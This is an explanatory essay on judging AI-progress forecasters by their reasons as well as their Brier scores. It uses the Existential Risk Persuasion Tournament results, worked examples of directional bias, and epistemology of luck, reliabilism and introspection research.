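# Judging AI forecasters by their reasons as well as their results

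## Why a correct forecast of fast AI progress proves little by itself

AI forecasters give probabilities or dates for developments in artificial intelligence (AI), such as the year a program will reach the gold-medal standard in a mathematics contest. People usually judge them by comparing their forecasts with what happened. One of the largest exercises of this kind is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Many of the questions will stay open for decades, but some of the short-run ones now have answers.

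### The tournament and its first results

About half of the participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts up to about two years ahead. The other half were experts in subjects relevant to the risks. The superforecasters had already been judged by their results. As *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out, superforecasters earn the name through measured accuracy alone, and they make up about 1.5% of a self-selected pool.

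Participants first forecast alone. They then joined an online group of either superforecasters or experts and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of argument and revision. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts to estimate biological risks, reports that people typically spent dozens of hours on it. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions due in 2024 and 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), bonuses also rewarded persuasive reasons and accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts, a method known as reciprocal scoring. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that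 superforecasters and experts did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion.

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 100% for how likely the forecaster thinks an event is, and the rationale is the forecaster's written reasons for that number. Organisers give each question a deadline and a rule for settling it, and the question resolves when the rule gives an answer. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) quotes a participant who was answering a question about MATH, a set of contest mathematics problems on which developers test AI models. The participant cited an earlier experiment run by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, in which forecasters had expected models to solve 12.7% of the problems by mid-2022. The true figure was 50.3%. "So I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress," the participant wrote.

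In September 2025 the institute published a follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Their worst miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across the Olympiad question and three benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), superforecasters had given the observed outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.

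The experts may have understood AI better, but over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups far outperformed a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which asked about unlikely events that did not occur or about quantities that move slowly. Expecting little to happen therefore improved accuracy on much of the full set of questions but reduced it on the AI questions.

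### How the Brier score works

Tournaments commonly measure accuracy with the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For one yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is a penalty, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that happens gets (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event does not happen, the same forecast gets 0.49. An answer of 50% gets 0.25 either way. Over a set of questions, the forecaster's score is the average.

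Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Someone who thinks the chance is q but reports p should expect a penalty of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. Shading the number up or down lowers the penalty on average only if the forecaster's belief was wrong and the change moves the forecast closer to the true chance.

A good average score depends on two abilities, and *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes both in its instructions to the models. The first is calibration, which means that about 70% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 70% probability should happen. The second is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The study calls this resolution, but discrimination is a clearer name because a forecasting question is also said to "resolve" when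 its outcome is settled.

The tournament's four AI outcomes show how the score behaves. The institute reports accuracy in standard deviations. The penalties below are calculated more simply, by treating each outcome as a yes-or-no question and each group's probability as one person's answer.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Penalty | Experts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
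| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

Every event in the table happened, so o is 1 in every row and the higher forecast always scores better. A person who knew nothing about AI and answered 100% each time would have had a perfect score.

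### What a directional lean is worth

A directional lean is a tendency to expect faster or slower progress, whatever the question. If the superforecasters had added 20 percentage points to each of their four answers, without learning anything about mathematics, language models or examinations, their average penalty would have fallen from 0.82 to 0.50. The experts' average penalty was 0.58, so this uniform increase would have been enough for the superforecasters to overtake the experts on the questions where the experts looked better.

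The algebra is short. If a forecaster adds an amount d to every answer, the average penalty changes by

2d(m − f) + d²

where m is the forecaster's average probability before the addition and f is the share of the events that happened. The change is an improvement whenever f is larger than m by more than d/2. For an addition of 20 points, that means the events must happen over ten percentage points more often than the forecaster had expected on average. Which events they are makes no difference to the result. In a period when most people's forecasts are too slow, anyone can collect this improvement, including someone who could not name a single cause of the progress.

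In an invented example, ten AI benchmarks each have a threshold that models might pass within a year, and ordinary informed opinion gives each a 60% chance. Ana has no real knowledge of the tests and adds 20 points to every forecast, giving all ten 80%. Ben has studied the tests and can tell which thresholds models will pass, but he is cautious and gives those 70% and the rest 20%.

| Benchmarks that fall | Informed opinion (60% on all) | Ana (80% on all) | Ben (70% or 20%) |
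|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.085 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.065 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.05 |

When nine of the ten fall, Ana and Ben are nearly level, and both are well ahead of informed opinion. When all ten fall, Ana wins. Ben's knowledge shows only in a mixed year, when he does much better than Ana. He could have lost by less in the fast years if he had been bolder, but his caution doesn't show that he knows less than Ana.

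A crude measure of discrimination would separate Ben from Ana. It is the average probability a forecaster gave to events that happened, minus the average for events that did not. Ben scores 50 points and Ana scores zero. But the calculation needs some events that did not happen, and in a year when every forecast event happens there are none. All four AI outcomes in the tournament happened, so nobody can use them to measure the experts' discrimination.

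Forecasts on ten benchmarks may also amount to far fewer than ten independent tests of the forecaster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, noted in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that models' scores on the five benchmarks it examined tend to rise together, perhaps because they depend on one underlying capability. A single strong model can then settle several questions in the same week, and a forecaster who got them all right may have made only one independent correct prediction.

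### Signs of a lean in the forecasting record

The tournament's climate questions allow a rough check on the experts. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both technologies. This made their climate forecasts less accurate than the superforecasters', although their AI forecasts had been more accurate.

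A tendency to forecast fast progress would produce that pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence about any one AI forecaster. The experts who were too hopeful about hydrogen were probably not the ones who forecast MATH better, since they came from different fields. Each field may attract people who believe in its technology, and the AI specialists may have picked, by luck or good judgment, the one that delivered.

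A forecaster's general outlook also seems to affect individual answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, in the tournament's long-run forecasts, participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological threats and nuclear weapons. This pattern concerns danger rather than speed, but it appears across subjects that have little to do with each other.

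Recruitment may also have contributed. Readers of the institute's announcement pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken risks from advanced AI seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. This is a reasonable guess, but the tournament did not test it.

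Part of the experts' advantage may have come from knowing about a recent result. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters thought it very unlikely that models would pass 55% on MATH by 2024. In July 2022, around the time those first forecasts were due, a model called Minerva raised the best score from 7% to 50%. Steinhardt thinks the superforecasters missed this result, perhaps for lack of time, and that the experts may have done better simply because they knew of it. Knowing the latest result helps people forecast, but it doesn't mean they understand why the next one will come.

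Leaning toward fast progress has not improved forecasts on every kind of question. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. It found no bias in either direction across all the questions together, but the forecasts were too low on benchmarks and too high on computing power and the number of research papers. A forecaster who shifted every forecast 20 points toward faster progress would have done better on benchmarks and worse on the other two, and a single average score would have hidden both changes. This is a good reason to score forecasters on several kinds of question, though most of the questions Prieto examined came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

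The 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed is a closer test, since most of its 421 forecasters already expected fast progress. Their median benchmark forecast was often close to the result. On the hard mathematics test FrontierMath, for example, it was 40% and the result was 40.7%. It was too low on the cybersecurity test Cybench (62%, against a result of 82%) and too high on the programming test SWE-bench Verified (88%, against 80.9%). Respondents who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but their forecasts were no more accurate. The formula above suggests that this is because a tendency to forecast higher doesn't improve accuracy when the average forecast is already about right.

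Later evidence again favours those who predicted fast progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts were less far off, and the leaders of AI companies had predicted only slightly too much progress. Ranking these groups by accuracy gives nearly the same order as ranking them by how much progress they predicted. Company leaders see unreleased models and research plans, so they had good reason to expect fast progress. But they also have products to sell and investors to persuade, so they would have had a motive to predict fast progress even in a slow year. Their accuracy alone doesn't show whether their forecasts came from what they knew or from what they wanted others to believe.

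Which group expects faster progress can also change. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when an AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. Superforecasters had expected slower AI progress than experts in 2022, but on this question they expected it sooner. They may have learned something about how AI develops, or they may have raised their numbers because earlier numbers had been too low, as the participant with the MATH rationale did.

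It is sensible for a forecaster to notice that forecasts of AI progress keep turning out too low and to correct for it. Someone who does this has learned something true about forecasters and deserves the better score. But the correction gives no indication of when to stop applying it, so if progress slowed, the forecaster would learn of it from a run of bad scores.

### The question that scores leave open

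People want to use forecasting scores as credentials. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Forecasting Research Institute looks forward to identifying the panel members who prove most accurate on AI benchmarks and seeing what they believe about other topics. That is a good use of a track record if the accuracy came from an understanding that also applies to those topics. If it came from a general lean toward predicting fast progress, the forecasters' other beliefs deserve extra weight only on questions where the same lean happens to help. The first results from the 2022 tournament are discouraging, because the institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

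More resolved questions will help, especially if progress disappoints on some of them. But waiting for them takes years, and people often have to decide whom to trust sooner. In the meantime, they have the forecasters' rationales. Steinhardt published his reasons alongside his forecasts in July 2022 and graded both a year later. He notes that if he had expected the gains on MATH to come mainly from better prompts, and they had come from larger models instead, his understanding of the situation would have been wrong even if his final number had been good.

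A reader can learn things from forecasters' reasons that are missing from their scores, whether the forecasters expected slow or fast progress. A superforecaster who gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance may have had a sound view of how models learn mathematics and missed one new training method, or may give low numbers to anything that has never happened before. The penalty is 0.95 in both cases, so the score can't show which explanation is right.

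## What it means to be right by luck

A person can believe something true by accident. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* traces the problem back to Plato, whose Socrates describes a jury that reaches the correct verdict because a skilled speaker won them over. The jurors have a true belief, but it isn't knowledge. Philosophers call this epistemic luck, which means being right in a way that one's reasons do not explain. An AI forecaster who correctly predicted fast progress may have been in the jurors' position, and so may one who correctly predicted a slow year.

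### Gettier's cases and the stopped clock

Until 1963, most philosophers who studied knowledge defined it as justified true belief. On this definition, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they have good grounds for believing it. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that these conditions are not enough.

In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know either of these things. His conclusion is true and he has good grounds for it, but it is true because of the coins in his own pocket, which he hasn't counted.

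In the other case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, but no idea where his friend Brown is. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, which follows because an either-or statement is true whenever one of its halves is. Jones is in fact driving a rented car and owns no Ford, but Brown, by coincidence, is in Barcelona.

Bertrand Russell had described similar accidents decades earlier. Griffin (2015) recalls two in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*. A man looks at a stopped clock at the one moment when it shows the right time. Another man correctly believes that the late prime minister's name began with B, but only because he thinks it was Balfour, when it was Campbell-Bannerman. Russell was attacking the simpler view that any true belief is knowledge, so he did not give either man good grounds for his belief. Such grounds are easy to add. For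 example, a repairer may have just returned the clock and promised that it works.

Forecasters can also be right by luck. In an invented example, Carla says in January that there is an 80% chance some AI model will pass a threshold on a mathematics benchmark by December, because a certain company plans to train a much larger model. The company drops the plan in March, but in November a rival passes the threshold with a small model and a training method Carla had never heard of. Her colleague Dev gives a 10% chance that any model will pass a different test, because he thinks models cannot follow long arguments. None passes, but only because a shortage of chips has delayed every large training run. Carla's Brier penalty is 0.04 and Dev's is 0.01. Both scores are very good, even though neither outcome happened for the reason the forecaster gave.

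### Luck in the evidence and luck in the truth

Some luck is harmless. In 1992, the philosopher Mylan Engel proposed distinguishing between being lucky to have the evidence and being lucky that the belief is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the first kind, which is harmless, with a bank robbery in which the robber's mask slips for a moment and the teller sees that he is the president of the bank. She was lucky to see his face, but having seen it, she knows who he is. *Review of Duncan Pritchard, Epistemic Luck* gives similar examples of an archaeologist who happens upon an important find and a detective who stumbles across a clue.

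Engel called this evidential luck. An AI forecaster has it if she hears about an unreleased model from a stranger at dinner and raises her forecast. If some experts in the 2022 tournament did better on MATH because they happened to have seen the Minerva result, they also had evidential luck, and that is no reason to think less of their forecasts.

Smith and Carla have veritic luck, from the Latin word for "true". Given the evidence they had, they were right by luck. Pritchard (2015), in *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem*, explains this kind of luck by how easily things could have gone otherwise. Philosophers call the alternatives possible worlds, and a world is close to ours if little would have to change to reach it. A lucky event happens in our world but fails to happen in many of the close ones.

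Low odds alone do not make an event lucky or unlucky. Pritchard compares a lottery ticket with a bet, at about the same supposed odds, that he, a philosopher, will win the 100 metres at the next Olympics. If the ticket loses, only a few balls would have had to fall differently for it to win. For the Olympic bet to pay off, the world would have had to be very different. Losing the lottery is therefore bad luck, while anyone should have expected to lose the bet.

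Pritchard derives from this account a condition on knowledge called safety. A person's true belief is safe if they could not easily have formed a false belief on the same basis. Suppose a farmer sees a hairy dog, mistakes it for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. His belief is true because there is a sheep hidden behind the dog, but it is unsafe because the sheep could easily have wandered off and he would still have believed there was one in the field. Pritchard gives the most weight to mistakes in the possible worlds most like the actual one, so safety comes in degrees.

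The words "on the same basis" matter because a method can be unsafe even when the belief it produced could not have been false. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to believe a mathematical statement or its negation, and the coin picks the true one. That belief could never have been false, but the coin could easily have picked the other. AI forecasting may contain many cases like this. If a benchmark was almost certain to be beaten that year, a prediction that it would be could hardly have failed, whatever the forecaster's reasons. But if the method behind the prediction was poor, the next prediction it produces could easily be wrong.

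A safe belief may still be right only by luck. The philosophers Avram Hiller and Ram Neta changed Gettier's second case so that Smith infers, from his false belief that Jones owns a Ford, that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown will not win a Grammy. Smith knows nothing about Brown's singing, which is so bad that Brown wins no Grammy in any nearby world. Smith could not easily have been wrong about the either-or statement, yet he is right only by luck. On Pritchard's wide reading of "basis", Smith's belief might count as unsafe, because the same evidence also leads him to the false belief about the Ford. But the verdict then depends heavily on how widely one reads "basis".

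Pritchard does not think safety is enough for knowledge. He imagines a helpful demon who changes the facts to fit whatever a person believes. The person's beliefs are then as safe as they can be, but their truth has nothing to do with the person's ability. Pritchard argues that knowledge also requires the person's success to come, to a significant extent, from their own ability.

### Reliable processes

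*What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979) argues that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, a theory known as reliabilism. Eyesight, memory and good reasoning are such processes, while wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation are not. Reliable processes sometimes fail, so a justified belief can be false. A belief can also be justified even if the believer can't defend it, as when someone learned a fact from excellent evidence but has since forgotten the evidence.

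Even a perfect reasoner can reach false conclusions from false premises, so Goldman asks only that reasoning usually lead to true conclusions when its premises are true. By that standard, there may be nothing wrong with Carla's reasoning. But she started from a false premise about one company's plans, and a reader deciding whether to trust her next forecast should find out how she came to believe that premise.

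### From beliefs to probabilities

These theories concern beliefs, which are true or false. But Carla said 80%, and she would not have been refuted even if every model had failed the test. A single outcome can prove a forecast false only if the forecaster said 0% or 100%. *Facts, Values and Quanta*, a paper on the meaning of probability, illustrates this with a lottery. Before the draw, people think that Alice is most unlikely to win. When she wins, they conclude that she was lucky, not that they were wrong.

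For a probability forecast, "being right" has to mean something like giving the actual outcome a higher probability than informed opinion did. A forecaster can do this in very different circumstances.

The simplest explanation for a low penalty is that a likely event happened. If the event had an 80% chance given everything anyone could have known, and the forecaster said 80%, the penalty of 0.04 needs no further explanation. The event would not happen in one out of five such cases, and the penalty would then be 0.64.

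A forecaster can also be right by luck when an unlikely event happens. Suppose the real chance was 5%, one forecaster said 5%, another said 90%, and the event took place. The first gets a penalty of 0.90 and the second gets 0.01. Over many such questions they would average about 0.05 and 0.77, so the second forecaster's mistake would soon show.

Carla was lucky in a different way, because her conclusion rested on a false reason. That could be true even if the event was likely and 80% was exactly the right probability. Scoring her on more questions will not necessarily expose the problem. If she uses the same false premise in twenty forecasts, and all twenty come true because of a training method she has never heard of, she will have an excellent record made up entirely of lucky successes. Readers who see only the outcomes are prone to outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result,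 and will probably think well of her reasoning.

One way to measure this luck is to correct the false reason and work out what the forecast would then have been. Suppose Carla had written that there was a 90% chance of the company's training its larger model, that some model would pass the threshold with a probability of 85% if it did, and 35% if it did not. Her forecast was then

0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.80

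The company did not train the model. Had she known this and kept her other beliefs, she would have forecast 35%, and her penalty would have been 0.42 instead of 0.04. If informed forecasters gave 60%, for a penalty of 0.16, she beat them only because of her mistake. She still deserves some credit for the 35%, since she had allowed that something else might bring about the outcome.

This suggests defining a successful probability forecast as epistemically lucky to the extent that its success depended on false reasons, or on causes that the forecaster's reasons left out. The correction must not give the forecaster new knowledge. If Carla also learned about the rival's training method, her forecast would go back up, which would hide her luck.

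A correct forecast isn't lucky in this sense just because the event nearly failed to happen. Pritchard discusses a case, due to Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh, in which someone correctly believes that the water in their glass is pure. The woman beside them would have poisoned it if she had lost the lottery, but she won. Pritchard thinks the belief is unsafe but that the drinker still deserves credit for being right. Similarly, a forecaster might reason soundly about AI progress in a year when parliament comes within one vote of banning large training runs. She made no mistake if she lowered her probability to allow for the ban, but if she never considered it, her probability was too high, even though the outcome didn't expose the error.

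We must judge long records with the same care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes how reliabilists have extended Goldman's theory to probabilities by scoring all those a process produces. The Brier score is one candidate, but it gives a high penalty for honest uncertainty. A person who correctly puts the chance that a dim shape is a horse at 60% should expect a penalty of 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% to everything.

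Calibration avoids that difficulty, but a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without good reasons. Goldman imagined someone who holds every opinion with 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, perhaps without a good reason for any of them. Ana, the invented forecaster who knew nothing about the tests, would also have been perfectly calibrated if she gave each of the ten benchmarks an 80% chance of falling and eight fell. The philosopher Jeff Dunn replies with a version of safety for probabilities, in which we look at how the process would have done in nearby worlds as well as the actual one. If only five benchmarks had fallen, Ana would have done worse than someone who answered 50% throughout.

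### Four hard cases

Compensating errors are two or more mistakes that cancel. Suppose a forecaster expects the computing power used to train the best model to grow eightfold in a year, and expects better methods to make each unit of it twice as effective. She therefore expects a sixteenfold improvement overall, and predicts the benchmark score that should follow. In fact, computing power and its effectiveness each grow fourfold, so the overall improvement is still sixteenfold and her prediction is exactly right. If she had known only the true growth in computing power, she would have expected an eightfold improvement. If she had known only the true effect of better methods, she would have expected a thirty-twofold one. Correcting both errors at once would leave her prediction unchanged, so a test for luck has to correct them one at a time. Otherwise, a forecaster who was wrong about every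 input could pass.

A false premise does not always undermine the conclusion drawn from it. The philosopher Peter Klein gives the example of a man who believes he has an appointment on Monday because he thinks his secretary told him so on Friday. He does have the appointment, but the secretary told him on Thursday. Klein argues that the man still knows about the appointment, because his false belief contains a true one, that the secretary told him, which is enough to support the conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the example as controversial, but the idea applies well to forecasts. The false premise that computing power will grow eightfold contains the true belief that it will grow a lot. That true belief is enough to support a forecast that scores will rise, but not a forecast of a particular score.

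Errors can cancel because of a forecaster's method, not only by luck. If someone breaks a problem into many parts and is as likely to guess too high as too low on each, the errors will usually partly cancel. A reliabilist would count that in favour of the method. But one lucky cancellation of two large errors is no evidence that a forecaster has such a method.

Outcomes with several sufficient causes are harder to judge, because the forecaster's premises may all be true. In an example from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, Pete strikes a match of a brand that has always lit. This match is too defective to light by friction, but a burst of radiation lights it as he strikes it. Carla's reason would likewise be true without explaining the result if the company had trained its larger model, that model had failed the test, and the rival's method had passed it.

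But suppose the larger model and the rival's method had both passed in the same month. The cause Carla named would then have been enough on its own, so she would not have been lucky, although her account would have been incomplete. Philosophers disagree about people who believe something for both good and bad reasons, and *Knowledge, Justification, and Reason-Based Belief* (2014) ends by presenting their case as a puzzle. Goldman thinks one good reason is enough, even when the believer also relies on a bad one. The puzzle is easier with probabilities, because credit can be divided between the reasons. If the good reason alone supported 60% and a bad one raised the forecast to 80%, the bad reason cut the penalty from 0.16 to 0.04, and only that improvement was luck.

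A forecaster can also identify the right mechanism but get the date wrong. Suppose she gives a 90% probability that a threshold will be passed by the end of December because larger models are coming, and a larger model passes it in February. Her penalty is 0.81. Her forecast was wrong, so she was not right by luck, but in Goldman's theory her belief may still have been justified. Her reasoning still deserves only limited credit, because a mechanism predicts very little without an estimate of how fast it will work. Someone who predicts every January that the threshold will be passed within the year will eventually be right by luck.

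The probabilities a forecaster wrote down for other dates distinguish a near miss from an excuse. If she gave 50% by December and 80% by the following June, a result in February roughly fits her forecast. If she gave 90% and 95%, she was confident but wrong about the speed, even though she had the cause right.

Finally, some accurate forecasters cannot say why they are accurate. The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance and no evidence that he has it. One day it leads him to believe that the president is in New York City. BonJour thought that Norman's belief was not justified, although the simple form of Goldman's theory implies that it is. Goldman later suggested that people judge such cases from a mental list of processes they have learned to trust or distrust, and that clairvoyance resembles the ones they distrust. People would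 probably judge an experienced AI researcher who says only "it feels like 70%" less harshly than Norman, because most of them have seen experienced judgment work.

If epistemic luck means being right in a way that one's reasons do not explain, those reasons should include every consideration that led to the forecast, whether or not the forecaster wrote it down. Otherwise, a forecaster who was right but gave no reasons would always count as lucky, even if her thinking followed the real causes of progress in a way she could not describe. When there is no rationale, readers lack evidence that she understood those causes, but the omission is not evidence that she was lucky.

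### From bad reasons to lower trust

The case for marking a forecaster down for bad reasons can be set out in steps.

1. The forecaster made successful forecasts, and certain reasons moved her to make them.
2. Those reasons were false, or named causes that did not bring the outcomes about.
3. The successes therefore depended on something that her reasons left out.
4. She will use the same reasons, or find new ones in the same way, for later forecasts.
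5. There is no good ground to expect that whatever she left out will keep favouring the answers she gives.
6. Her later forecasts therefore deserve less trust than her record alone would suggest.

The conclusion is comparative, so she may still be better than most people. One failed premise also gives step 2 little support, because a premise about the future is itself a forecast. Carla gave a 90% chance that the company would train its model, and even well-judged 90% forecasts fail one time in ten. Step 4 is false of someone who studies her successes as carefully as her failures and changes her mind. But most of the dispute is about step 5.

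A reliabilist can answer that a long accurate record is the missing ground. Goldman gives the example of Geraldine, who sinks more than 80% of her shots at the local gym. Her friend Henry, who watches her, can reasonably conclude that her technique is reliable even though he cannot describe it in any detail. By the same argument, if a forecaster with a strange theory of AI keeps beating everyone else, her theory is evidently part of a process that works. Her critics may have a better explanation of AI progress and still make worse forecasts. The record would be enough for somebody who only needs accurate forecasts.

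A forecaster's record may not carry over when conditions change. Philosophers discuss a technical form of this concern as the generality problem. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman challenge reliabilists to specify which process is supposed to be reliable. In their best-known example, Smith looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple tree near his house. The process might be vision, or recognising trees in good light, and these are not equally reliable. A forecaster's record has the same ambiguity. It might reflect skill at forecasting AI, skill at forecasting benchmarks while spending on computing power rises quickly, or a habit of naming a higher number than other people. All three descriptions fit the same successes, but they lead to different expectations for a year in which spending stops rising.

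Reliability can also change with time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Matthew Frise's objection that relying on the weather forecast is more reliable now than it was twenty years ago. The reliabilist therefore has to say which period counts. Henry's confidence in Geraldine comes from watching her play indoors, so he should be less sure of her on a windy court.

Goldman raised a more extreme version himself. He imagined a benevolent demon who arranges the world so that wishes usually come true, which would make wishful thinking a reliable process there. He was unsure what to say about this case, but one of his suggestions was to count a process's success only in surroundings that nobody has arranged to suit it. A run of fast years in AI has a similar effect for people who hope for fast progress, because their hopes come true for as long as the run lasts.

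An invented calculation shows how far each side is right. A reader thinks it equally likely that a forecaster understands AI progress and that she merely leans toward expecting a lot of it. While progress is fast, either kind of forecaster calls 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If progress slows, the one who understands it still gets 80% and the one who leans gets 30%. A record from the fast years cannot separate them, so the reader stays at 50%. The reader then checks her reasons and finds most of them false. Suppose this would happen 20% of the time with a forecaster who understands and 60% of the time with one who leans. The chance that she understands falls to

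(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25

| | Before checking her reasons | After finding most of them false |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she understands AI progress | 50% | 25% |
| Expected accuracy if progress stays fast | 80% | 80% |
| Expected accuracy if progress slows | 55% | 42.5% |

The reliabilist is right about the fast years, when knowing her reasons doesn't change how often we should expect her to be correct. Her bad reasons matter only if progress slows. A more varied record could outweigh them. On the same assumptions, five independent correct answers from a slow period would move the odds that she understands from 3 to 1 against to about 45 to 1 in favour. A long record is therefore stronger evidence than a few failed premises if it covers both fast and slow periods, but not if it covers only fast years.

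Good reasons can stop applying too, since a real cause of progress may run out. If a forecaster has stated her mechanism, other people can see when this is happening. Suppose she wrote that more computing power will bring better models. If the growth of computing power stalls, readers know, before any of her old forecasts resolves, that those forecasts no longer apply. If models keep improving at the same pace anyway, readers know that her mechanism was at best part of the explanation.

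## Whether the written reasons are the ones behind the forecast

The reasons a forecaster writes down can differ from the ones that led to her number. She may write that larger models will bring better scores when she settled on 80% because a colleague had said 80%. Grading her rationale would then test what she knows about larger models, but not how she forecasts. Even with careful grading standards, a grader can give full marks to a well-argued reason that had no effect on the forecast. This can happen even when she is honest, because people often don't know what influenced their judgments.

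### What people know about their own reasons

The best-known evidence is an experiment reported in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers suggested it.

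Another experiment they describe is closer to forecasting. Sixty students guessed how University of Michigan students had behaved, on average, in three psychology experiments. Some of them first learned what one randomly chosen participant had done. This information moved some estimates strongly towards that participant's behaviour and had no effect on others, yet these students reported relying on it moderately every time.

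Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people are asked for the reasons behind a judgment, they work out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an outsider would. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea with a job application, varying details such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants read the application, rated the applicant, and then said how much each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed what effect such details would have.

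For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports closely matched the real effects (a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the outsiders' guesses did just as well (0.98). For ratings of likeability, the readers' reports had a correlation of −0.31 with the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses were no better. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

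That standard is hard to meet in AI forecasting, where everyone knows the usual explanations. Most readers would expect a forecaster to write that "more computing power will bring better models," so she could sincerely give that reason even if something else had led her to her number. But Nisbett and Wilson found that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could report with some accuracy how they had weighed different factors, probably because their training had taught them what weights to use. A forecaster who calculates her number from a written formula can also report how she weighed them.

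Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that position may have been only one of several causes of their choices. They also acknowledged that the experiments could not show that people are never right about their reasons. According to a summary on PhilArchive, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that some of the statistical tests were inappropriate and that no evidence could have refuted the theory as stated. When they reanalysed the job-application experiment, they found signs that people did have access to their own thinking.

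A philosophical criticism, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that researchers have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes. A shopper might correctly remember comparing the knit of the stockings without knowing that their position had swayed the choice. Likewise, a forecaster's rationale may accurately record that she spent an hour thinking about computing power but wrongly give this as the reason she said 80% instead of 60%.

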